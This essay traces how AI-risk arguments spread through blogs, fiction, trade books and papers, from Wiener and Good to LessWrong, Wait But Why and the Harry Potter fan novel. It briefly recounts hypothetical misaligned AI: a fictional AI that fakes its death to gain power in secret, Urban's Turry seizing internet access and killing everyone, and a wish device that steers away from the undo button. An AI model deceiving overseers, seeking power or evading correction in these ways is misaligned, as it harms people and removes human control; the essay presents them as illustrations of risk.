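# Blogs, books, fiction and peer-reviewed papers as ways to raise awareness of AI risk

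## Who was trying to persuade whom, and by what routes

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Writers raised the idea long before computers existed, but organised attempts to persuade others of it began only around 2000, in a few small communities, mostly outside universities. Their members have tried blog posts, fan fiction, trade books, near-future scenarios, journal articles and preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review), and have argued over which to use.

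The claim is that people may build AI systems that outdo them at most things, fail to give those systems the aims they intended, and then be unable to stop them. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and most of the worry about AI risk is that nobody will solve it in time.

The best-known wording is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that lowering the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the names of Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced systems. The statement leaves out how extinction would happen and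 how likely it is, which presumably made it easier to sign. Others go much further, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which calls extinction the default outcome and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

### Warnings before there was a community

In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), posted a timeline of early warnings on LessWrong, a public forum (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The timeline starts with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged war to the death on machines, and ends in 1993. Four of its thirteen entries lead with fiction: a play, a novelette and two novels. Muehlhauser says that one of the novels, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), features an AI that fakes its own death to gather power in secret, an idea that philosophers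 took up decades later.

Among scientists, the usual starting point is Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed an adapted text, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, on 6 May 1960. Wiener (1960) argued that a machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing, so their criticism can come too late to matter. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of training and play. If people cannot step in once a machine is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the examples of a bottle factory programmed for maximum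 output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's talk of extinction back to Wiener's essay, and reads it as expressing a fear that capable machines will question human control and try to reverse it. That reading has some support, since Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up running their masters. But the sentence Wang quotes about the dominance of the machine is Wiener's restatement of Butler, and the machines in the bottle factory example don't rebel. They cause trouble by carrying out a badly chosen instruction too fast, which is much closer to what people now call the alignment problem.

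I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the other half of the argument. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. That condition is easy to miss because *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early.

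Good's text ran to 58 pages in *Advances in Computers*, an edited scholarly series from Academic Press. In a footnote reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he dated the first talk to October 1962, the first draft to April 1963 and the amended draft to May 1964. The volume came out in 1965. In 1970, according to Muehlhauser, Good called for an association to consider the implications and said he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

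Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name, the Singularity. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling" with it. Vinge (1993) treated the idea at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's passage on the explosion and complained that Good had not followed it to its "most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought people could neither prevent the event nor confine the machines, and he named physical extinction as one possible result, though perhaps not the most frightening. He wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and it appeared in NASA's conference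 proceedings. A slightly changed version ran in *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine, and Vinge let anyone copy the whole text for free.

By 2001 the case was being made entirely outside scholarly venues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher then aged 21, had spent eight months on a design for AI that would reliably benefit people. On 18 April he told a mailing list, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), that the draft was circulating "in the community first". The Singularity Institute, where he was research fellow, published the finished version itself on 15 June. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) ran to more than 270 pages, with praise from two sympathetic technologists at the front and a long list of frequently asked questions collected from mailing lists. Yudkowsky asked academics and futurists for comments. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was among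 those who replied, on his own university web page. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard objected that the institute had ignored politics, and quoted Yudkowsky's expectation that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

*Science* and Academic Press published the first two warnings, but neither led to a research field. MIRI, which describes itself as the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem, opened twenty years after the date by which Good had hoped the discussion would be done. This shows that publishing in a respectable venue was not enough, but it is only weak evidence about venues in general, since computers in 1965 gave most readers little cause for alarm.

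### The communities

Yudkowsky found his first readers on mailing lists. The Extropians list, for people who expected technology to transform humanity, opened in 1991. Muehlhauser says that ideas Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in public first came up in its private discussions. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a second list, SL4, started in February 2000, and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July that year.

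MIRI, which took that name in 2013, was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By its own account, Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, and LessWrong grew out of them. MIRI counts those posts as field-building, which means deliberate work to bring people, money and institutions into a field. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as growing, shaping or improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". The Alignment Forum, a later offshoot of LessWrong, carries alignment research, and only approved members can post there.

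The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024, was part of Oxford University's philosophy faculty and the Oxford Martin School. Its staff wrote for philosophers. For example, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, published in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*, Armstrong defended a version of Bostrom's thesis that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The institute's work overlapped with that of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* together.

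Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, brought in people and, above all, money. Its largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page on the movement's main forum, the EA Forum, puts Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI at more than $14.7 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $900,000, and Effective Altruism Funds just over $670,000. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried started his own fund in 2022, but it dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year.

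Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied these overlapping groups as outsiders in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They contend that the groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), scholars have blamed the field's ties to effective altruism and to the self-described rationalists around LessWrong for ideological sameness and for shutting out other voices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would replace reliance on trust and reputation with documentation that outsiders can check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* presents the insiders' case that building their own ecosystem freed them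 from academia's baggage, but warns that they may also have lost some of its strengths.

### How each route works

Someone writing about AI risk has roughly six ways to publish. The times and costs given here are typical, but individual cases vary a good deal.

| Route | Who decides what appears | Time until it appears | Who mostly reads it | Cost to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog or forum post | The writer, sometimes with site moderators | Minutes | People who already follow the site | Writing time |
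| Fiction | The writer, if online; a publisher, if in print | Minutes per chapter online; a year or more in print | People who came for a story | Writing time, sometimes years of it |
| Trade book | An editor at a publishing house | Often a year or more after the manuscript | General readers, reviewers, journalists | Months or years of writing; the publisher pays for production |
| Preprint | Moderators who check topic and form | Days | Researchers who watch new papers in their subject | No fee on arXiv, the main server |
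| Journal article | An editor, on the advice of specialists | Several months to more than a year | Specialists in one discipline | Often no fee; open access can cost thousands of dollars |
| Machine-learning conference paper | Reviewers and senior researchers who weigh their reports | Three to five months from a fixed deadline | Machine-learning researchers in universities and companies | Registration and usually travel |

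In peer review, other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. A journal editor may reject the paper immediately or send it to two or three specialists, who are usually anonymous. They recommend rejection, acceptance or changes, and the paper may go through several rounds. A rejected author starts again at another journal. Conferences have a single round in which reviewers score the paper and the author has a short time to respond. A rejected paper must wait for the next deadline. Machine learning moves so fast that its researchers treat the large conferences as their main place to publish, whereas philosophers use journals.

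A trade publisher judges whether people will buy the book, so checking the argument mostly falls to the author and any friends who read the draft. The wait for publication can be long and hard to predict. In May 2013 Muehlhauser was 75 percent confident that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would appear between October 2013 and April 2014. By September he had moved the range to March 2014 through June 2015, and he attributed most of the delay to the publisher, Oxford University Press.

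Readers criticise forum posts after publication, through comments and votes, but nobody has to respond or change anything. The criticism can also be misdirected. When a LessWrong user linked the paper by Ahmed and colleagues, the first commenter complained that the introduction was hard to read, and the user had to explain that someone else had written it. A preprint gets even less organised scrutiny, though other researchers can cite it as they would an article. The main drawback of the academic routes is the time they take, because an author has to recast the argument as a contribution to an existing literature. In 2011 and 2012, the Singularity Institute debated whether journals were worth that time.

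### Who was supposed to be persuaded

The routes reach different people, who can do different things. Recruits can devote their careers to AI risk. Machine-learning researchers can change what their field works on, and they tend to want an experiment or at least a problem precise enough to study. Philosophers can find flaws in an argument or give it credibility. Members of the public can become concerned about AI risk and can vote.

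Donors are a small audience. When Open Philanthropy explained one of its grants to MIRI, it noted that the opinions on the page were primarily those of three named people (two programme officers and the executive director). A technical report can therefore succeed even if only those three people finish it.

Officials became a target audience late. Yudkowsky marked regulation with a minus sign in the table of contents of a 2001 text, whereas MIRI has addressed policymakers and the general public directly since 2023. Many officials already have their own meaning for "safety", so they could agree that AI safety matters without having the extinction argument in mind. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats safety as the prevention of ordinary harms such as discrimination, with California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which aimed to prevent mass casualties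 and large financial damage. At the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not also existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

### Reach and influence

A text's reach is how many people encountered it and who they were, while its influence is what they believed or did because of it. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer-science student who illustrates the difference. She cares about the ethics of her subject, joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the online forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a technology company, where she builds large language models.

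The book reached her, and a sales or download count would record that, but it is harder to say whether it influenced her. She was already looking for a group of this kind before she opened it, and the forums, the other students or a good salary might have led her to the same job. Even if it did influence her, a writer who wanted fewer people building powerful AI would hardly count her new job as a success. Sales, page views and citations mostly measure reach. Measuring influence requires asking readers what changed their minds, or showing a text to one group and withholding it from another, and researchers have since tried both.

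## LessWrong and the Sequences: building a community by blog

Yudkowsky had been promoting his ideas about AI on mailing lists for years when, in November 2006, he began writing for Overcoming Bias, a new group blog about why people believe false things and how they can do better. The other main writer was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky began posting daily in August 2007 and continued until May 2009. On his personal website, he writes that he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster, and he calls the experiment "a smashing success".

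Yudkowsky's posts covered probability theory, the psychology of bias, evolution, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. Most were short. The six he posted between 7 and 12 February 2009, for example, each take three to seven minutes to read. The posts also depended heavily on one another, and his website links to a graph of these dependencies. Series of posts on a single theme were called "sequences", and people now call the whole collection the Sequences.

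In early 2009 the old posts became the first content on a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted on posts. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* dates the move to February, and EA Forum dates the founding to early March. Both may be right, since on 9 February Yudkowsky was still telling readers the site wasn't ready. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. In 2015 the Sequences came out as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with 333 essays in six parts. Readers could pay what they wanted, including nothing.

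### Why reasoning came before AI

Yudkowsky told his readers about his plan while he was carrying it out. In *...And Say No More Of It* (2009), posted a few weeks before LessWrong opened, he gave one of his motives: "First, produce rationalists", and then try to recruit some of them. By rationalists he meant people who work at forming accurate beliefs and act on the result of a calculation even when it feels wrong. He wanted recruits for Friendly AI, the goal of his 2001 design.

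Yudkowsky started with rationality partly because he had spent years trying to launch a movement about the Singularity directly, and "it just wasn't getting traction". He thought rationality was an easier subject because many people already respected it and the New Atheists had created an audience for it. It also gave ordinary supporters something to do. He gave the example of a lawyer who volunteers for an hour in a soup kitchen. She would do more good by working that hour and donating her pay, but volunteering makes her more likely to donate later. Research on Friendly AI offered supporters no similar activity, whereas people who cared about rationality could hold events, hand out flyers or write to newspapers.

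The last reason was that thinking about AI made people lose interest in the work that had to come first. Nobody could safely build the AI before someone had worked out the theory, which required theorists, money and a supply of mathematically able people who accepted a certain view of the mind. Flyers might help with all of this, but people who were thinking about building the AI found them unbearably dull. He also thought that AI, like quantum mechanics and consciousness, tended to drive people crazy even when there was truth behind the claims. So he asked for a ban on the topic for LessWrong's first two months, and the site's "About" page told users to avoid the Singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) until the end of April.

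Some readers disliked the ban, and one protested that he had come for the AI material. Another thought the plan incoherent, because a writer who makes any move towards a hidden goal can't faithfully serve the stated one. Yudkowsky argued in the post itself that the stated goal had to be pursued for its own sake, even if that meant losing most of the rationalists to other interests. A later commenter still thought LessWrong should separate from the Singularity Institute, since the site's promise to refine "the art of human rationality" was good enough to stand alone.

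Later accounts differ in emphasis. According to a LessWrong wiki page, Yudkowsky turned to teaching after his AI safety research went more slowly than he wanted, and he hoped to create a culture that would keep producing researchers. In the ebook's preface, dated February 2015, Yudkowsky described the aim as passing on a way of thinking that schools don't teach, without mentioning recruitment. The 2009 post is better evidence of why he chose a blog, because he wrote it before he knew whether the plan would work.

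The preface also lists five mistakes, two of which concern persuasion. He had picked grand, abstract problems as examples when everyday ones would have been easier to practise on, and he had been rude about ideas he considered stupid, such as homeopathy. He still thought mockery sometimes woke people up, but he had come to worry about building a community that normally responded to outsiders with contempt.

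### From reader to donor or employee

Daily posts give people a reason to come back to a blog, and posts that build on each other give them a reason to read the archive. Readers of the Sequences who reached the posts on AI might already have read a hundred others by the same author and agreed with most of them. That makes the AI posts easier to follow, but it also means that readers are persuaded partly by their trust in the author, when the argument alone should persuade them.

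Readers took part by commenting. The six posts from that week in February 2009 have between 21 and 82 comments each, though some were added years later. The post just before them, the last instalment of a science fiction story, has 196. Readers also worked unpaid on the material, writing summaries of the posts for a wiki, often more than one per post, and later re-posting the whole series in order so that newcomers could discuss it.

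The community also developed its own vocabulary. To "update" is to change a belief in response to evidence, and to "shut up and multiply" is to do the calculation and accept the answer. An "inferential distance" is the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to convey. These terms save a lot of time between people who know them, but they also mark who belongs and make the writing harder for everyone else.

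Readers then began meeting in person, in local groups in London and other cities. In 2012 people from the community founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught the skills in workshops. Some readers gave money, and others took jobs at the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser was a LessWrong reader before he ran the institute. Nate Soares, a programmer at Google, posted notes on LessWrong in 2013 as he worked through the institute's recommended textbooks. He joined its staff in 2014 and was running it a year later. These two careers are evidence that the blog influenced readers as well as reaching them, although both men had presumably been looking for something of the kind.

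LessWrong depended on a steady supply of posts, but around 2013 many of its core members drifted away to their own blogs, such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect* (MinibearRex, 2013) put one of Yudkowsky's statements of purpose up for a second discussion that February, and nobody commented. *A Brief History of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes a steady fall in activity through 2015 and 2016, by which time some people thought LessWrong was finished. Oliver Habryka and his colleagues took charge of the site in 2017 and gave it its first full-time developers. It had previously relied on volunteers.

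That made LessWrong a more expensive blog to run. By June 2022 it had received nearly $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. In late 2024 its parent organisation asked readers and other donors for about $3 million to keep the site and a conference venue going.

Many new users now come to LessWrong for AI first, where earlier readers came to the subject through rationality. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the site's moderators announced that they were reconsidering their standards because so many new users were arriving to talk about AI, with no particular attachment to the site's habits of argument. Yudkowsky had feared in 2009 that AI would crowd out rationality, and it more or less did once the outside world became interested in AI.

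### One post: a wish and a burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which Yudkowsky posted on 24 November 2007, makes the central argument about AI through a thought experiment that doesn't involve AI. He asks the reader to imagine owning an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time until some chosen outcome occurs. If you set it to "heads" and toss a coin, you will see heads. The pump has no mind and doesn't understand English, so you have to define the outcome in terms it can measure.

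Now your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You use a photograph to pick her out and tell the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, moving her rapidly away from the centre. The device has a button to press if you regret your wish, and it steers away from futures in which anyone presses that button. As you reach for it, a burning beam falls on you.

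The reader's first reaction is to fix the wish by asking for her to come out alive. Yudkowsky then asks whether a crushed foot would be acceptable, what if she survives with severe brain damage, and whether a frozen head counts as a person. Each repair covers one bad outcome and leaves others, because the things a rescuer would care about don't fit into a short description. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A powerful AI system searching for ways to meet a goal resembles the pump. It may find routes its designers never thought of, and it will avoid only what the goal tells it to avoid. This is the same problem as in Wiener's bottle factory, but Yudkowsky adds that writing a better instruction won't solve it.

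A journal article could make the same argument, and Yudkowsky published a conference paper on it in 2011. But he would have struggled to get a referee to accept the story of the mother, the wheelchair and the beam. The story is in the second person, so readers propose repairs and watch them fail, which teaches them more effectively than being told that specifications are incomplete. The post cites no literature and defines few terms. It could link to earlier posts for anything it took for granted, and readers who thought they had a safe wish could post it in the comments.

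But the looseness of the 2007 post led to a dispute sixteen years later. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued on LessWrong that people at MIRI had expected it to be hard to get a machine to understand human values, and that GPT-4 already judged everyday outcomes much as a sensible person would. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had never doubted a very capable machine would understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. Yudkowsky later added a note above the post saying it wasn't about whether a machine could understand human values, and that its example didn't involve an AI.

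He has a point, since a mindless pump can't misunderstand anyone. But the post doesn't distinguish the two claims, and a reader in 2007 could easily have come away with the one Barnett attacked. A referee might have asked which was meant. The story also assumes a device that pursues a crude measure with no judgement of its own. The note doesn't settle whether training produces systems like that, and a thought experiment can't answer that question.

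The blog also let Yudkowsky debate a serious opponent. In late 2008 he and Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this might happen, while Hanson expected gains to spread across the economy, as they had in earlier technological revolutions. They answered each other within days, and other writers joined in. MIRI collected the exchange as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Neither man changed the other's mind, but readers could see an economist press the weak points of the argument at a length few journals would have allowed.

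### Counting readers

By Yudkowsky's count, Overcoming Bias drew around 250,000 pageviews a month, or about 8,000 a day, during the daily posting. LessWrong reports a peak of more than 15,000 a day but doesn't date it. Bloom reported in 2019 that activity had recovered after the relaunch and then stayed level. None of these numbers covers the period since ChatGPT's release, when LessWrong's audience changed most, so they are a poor guide to its size in 2026.

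These figures are modest for a site with this reputation, and they overstate the number of people, since one person who works through the archive may account for several hundred pageviews. The count also gives a future director such as Soares no more weight than any other reader. Comments and votes are a little more informative, but they come from the minority who like to write in public.

People influenced by the Sequences often attest to their influence. *Read the Sequences*, a post on the EA Forum, says that many people doing valuable work in effective altruism first got interested through the Sequences or the Harry Potter novel. It also complains that newer members, especially those who joined through university groups, tend to dismiss the material as weird.

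### Wait But Why

Tim Urban, an outsider, took the argument to a much larger public through his blog, Wait But Why. It was a humour and explainer site illustrated with stick figures, and its best-known posts were about procrastination and unhappy young professionals. In January 2015 he published a two-part series, *The AI Revolution*. He told readers that the series had taken him three weeks because he couldn't believe what he was reading.

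The first part explains why AI might go from narrow skills to human level and then quickly past it. The second, which relies heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is about what happens next. Its main story is about Turry, a robot arm that a small company trains to write a friendly marketing note in convincing handwriting. As Turry gets cleverer, she asks for an internet connection, and her makers allow her an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead and she is turning the planet into notes. Urban stresses that she never became evil and was still doing the job she was given.

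Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, guessed soon afterwards that the posts were already among the most widely read introductions to the subject since the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bestseller from a decade earlier. He agreed with them in general and published a list of corrections on his own blog. The series got little other checking, and his corrections came after most people had read it.

Elon Musk recommended the series on Twitter, and within months he had invited Urban to interview him and write about his companies. The series can't have convinced Musk of the risk, because he had already warned about AI in 2014, after reading Bostrom, and had announced a $10 million donation for safety research a week before Urban's first part appeared.

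Urban's readers had come for other topics, and most moved on to his next post on a different subject. Whatever his effect on public awareness, he offered no forum for AI research and no institute to join, so his site had little of what turned LessWrong's readers into staff.

### A study from outside

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues began studying the wider community in 2022 at Princeton, and published the results in *First Monday*, a peer-reviewed journal about the internet, on 14 April 2024. They started with the list of people and projects that Bankman-Fried's fund had supported, then examined what the community did in public. They used the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's idea of an "epistemic culture". She had compared how physicists and biologists establish facts, and found large differences. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* classes the study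 as an ethnography, a description of a group based on close observation.

Ahmed and colleagues treated the forums and career advice as one site, and forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as three more. Advisers at the careers website 80,000 Hours rank problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. Many of the research papers circulate on the forums without peer review. Funders use the prizes to pay for answers to questions they choose. In September 2022, for example, Bankman-Fried's fund announced a contest for arguments that would change its estimates about AI.

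Their main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The imagined student in their introduction might find a forecast that puts human-level AI ten years away, decide to change career, and use career advice to choose where to go. She then writes research for the forum where she found the forecast, perhaps hoping to win a prize, and the next student finds her work there. By then she also has colleagues and a salary that depend on the problem being real. Members carry these ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations, and the authors think this explains why a small group has had so much influence on public debate about AI.

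The first half of that loop is hard to dispute, since Yudkowsky described much the same plan in 2009. The second half is less surprising than it sounds, because economics departments also recruit students with a set of standard books and publish work that attracts the next intake. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. A loop like this doesn't make the beliefs inside it false, but it does make their popularity there weak evidence that they are true. The lack of checking is a more damaging criticism. Ahmed has said that a sense of urgency leads people to build on one another's unreviewed work very quickly, and that she would like the field's leading figures to have to explain what the world loses if they are wrong.

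Wang reads the study as describing the culture behind much current research and policymaking, but four sites are too few to support that claim. *Epistemic Norms* accepts the warning about a monoculture but criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for setting no standard for good research in the field. The study does seem to lack one, but the criticism seems odd because ethnographers don't usually set standards for the people they observe.

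The critics also objected to mainstream venues. The study came out in a special issue on AI and power, and Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports the editors' complaint that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print. Yudkowsky's circle had also made its case outside academic publishing, partly because it expected little from its gatekeepers.

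Members have said little in direct reply to the paper, but many had already made some of the same criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer spoke to 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes the community had made. Their answers varied, but recurring ones included insularity, too little independent thought, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and putting people off with extreme views. Most of them thought the community had handled a real problem badly, whereas Ahmed doubts that extinction deserves the attention and money it gets.

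## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality: persuading through fiction

LessWrong had several hundred essays, a lot for a newcomer with only a passing interest to read. From 28 February 2010 they could start with a story instead, when Yudkowsky, under the pen name Less Wrong, posted the opening of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on FanFiction.Net, where amateurs post stories set in other writers' worlds. He posted the last of its 122 chapters on 14 March 2015. The full story has more than 660,000 words, which makes it longer than *War and Peace*.

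In J. K. Rowling's original, the orphaned Harry lives with his aunt Petunia and her spiteful husband, Vernon Dursley, who make him sleep in a cupboard. In Yudkowsky's version, Petunia instead marries Michael Verres, an Oxford professor of biochemistry, who lets Harry read whatever he likes. Harry therefore arrives at the wizards' school knowing about controlled experiments and cognitive bias, and he wants to find out how magic works. He also thinks death is a problem people should solve, and by the end he is planning to use the Philosopher's Stone to make everyone immortal.

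Yudkowsky put the lessons into the plot. On the train to school, Harry gives Hermione a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised around 1960. He tells her that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and that she may test other triplets before she guesses it. She tests only triplets that fit the rule she has in mind, gets a yes each time, and announces a rule that is too narrow, because any three numbers in rising order would have passed. Yudkowsky had already explained this experiment in the Sequences, but here readers watch a very clever girl get it wrong, and many of them probably make the same mistake.

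The novel hardly mentions AI. When a LessWrong user brought up Friendly AI in a post about the book, Yudkowsky edited the mention out, explaining that if fans couldn't "shut up about FAI while talking about Harry Potter", they might have a problem. The main reference to AI in the novel is an in-joke near the end. Rowling's magic mirror has a backwards inscription about showing the viewer's heart's desire. In Yudkowsky's version, the backwards words include "coherent extrapolated volition", his name for a 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Readers unfamiliar with the idea would miss the reference. When a reader teased him for mentioning AI after all, he answered that a passing reference didn't contaminate the plot.

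### How a story could lead readers to AI

Yudkowsky wrote the novel to promote the reasoning skills he taught on LessWrong, which fits his 2009 plan to start with rationality. But he has also said that the plot "spontaneously burped" into his mind while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, so he didn't choose the form by comparing it with the alternatives.

The pointers to AI were outside the story. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a page on the fan culture wiki Fanlore, lists the email alerts for new chapters, ebook versions, podcast, fan translations and author's notes on the novel's website. In the notes Yudkowsky could write about other subjects, including LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality. At one point he also tied the pace of new chapters to donations to the institute, which relied on readers being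 eager for the next chapter, as few readers of journal articles are for the next article.

Serial publication also let Yudkowsky set his readers exercises, and they did them for fun, which is rare with a textbook. In early 2015 he left Harry surrounded by armed enemies and told readers to work out an escape within sixty hours, or he would publish a shorter and sadder ending. Readers found a way out in time.

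Since J.K. Rowling owns the characters, nobody could legally sell the book. Yudkowsky therefore needed no publisher and earned no royalties, and anyone with an internet connection could read it for free. The book mainly required his time, over five years in which he was also supposed to be doing research on AI.

### Counting readers

*April 2019* (2019) is a grant report from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund that pays for work on humanity's long-run prospects. In it, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, one of the fund's managers, estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read the novel, if not more, but he didn't explain the estimate. He also wrote that it had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on FanFiction.Net. That claim is easier to check, but review counts are a poor guide to the number of readers because one reader can review every chapter.

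Russian fans translated the novel and raised 11 million rubles to print it without profit, a record for Russian crowdfunding according to prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*. Mikhail Samin, who organised the printing, gives the run as 21,000 copies in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* (HPMOR is the fans' abbreviation). Each copy is a set of three hardcover volumes. About 11,000 copies went to the campaign's backers, many of whom must have read the story already, so the printing added less to the novel's reach than the total suggests.

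### Books for mathematics olympiad winners

Habryka discussed readership because he was recommending a grant. Mikhail Yagudin had applied for $28,000 to give the novel to everyone who qualified for two competitions for school students, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad of 2019 in Kyiv and the International Mathematical Olympiad of 2020 in St Petersburg. About 200 students would take part in the first and 450 in the second. That is $43 per student for a set of four hardcover volumes. Yagudin called this an upper bound and expected the Kyiv sets to cost between $34 and $40.

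Habryka considered how the novel affects readers, whether olympiad students were the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the project. He wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people had joined through the novel, including some of the fund's own managers and some recipients in the same round. He thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well, because its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses whose predictions fail. The story's world also obeys rules, so readers can work out what is coming, and some did. He added that the characters care about humanity's long-term future and act on that concern.

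He considered olympiad students promising because the competitions select strongly for intelligence and the students haven't yet made commitments such as choosing a university. He called the team "the weakest link in the argument". He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, but he was reassured by reports that the team was coordinating with the group behind the Russian printing. Samin, who led that group, later said the two had not coordinated and that he learned of the grant only after the fact.

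The argument depends mainly on its first step, which has a gap. Habryka started from people who had joined the community and found that many had read the novel. To predict what 650 unsolicited copies would do, he needed to know how many people had read it in total and how many of them changed their plans. If the novel had a few hundred thousand readers and a few hundred took up work on AI risk, a gift to 650 students would produce about one recruit, who might have found the free version anyway. Olympiad students could well be more receptive than the average reader, but nobody had measured by how much.

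In the same round, the fund gave several people $30,000 each for independent research, so recruiting even one more researcher of that quality might still have justified the cost of the books.

Habryka also posted his reasoning on the EA Forum, where the grant became the most contentious item in the round. In the longest critique, a critic wrote that it "feels right but lacks evidence and careful analysis". He argued that books about effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant for bringing students into the movement, that a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free online, and that olympiad winners hardly needed to be taught reasoning. He was also alarmed that the organisers seemed to have promised the books before they had the money, and thought a newcomer who saw the grant would be "utterly disenchanted" with the movement.

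Yagudin replied that he had promised nothing and had only asked the olympiads whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. Some of the organisers were willing to hand out anything only because they had read the novel and liked it, and they wouldn't have given out effective altruist books as prizes. On the point about reasoning, Habryka and others replied that skill at competition problems differs from judgement about open questions, and that very able students often lack that judgement.

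Another defender cited a finding by the economists Agarwal and Gaule that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad are fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, as PhD graduates of the ten best American departments. The finding supports the choice of students, but it isn't evidence that this was the right book to give them.

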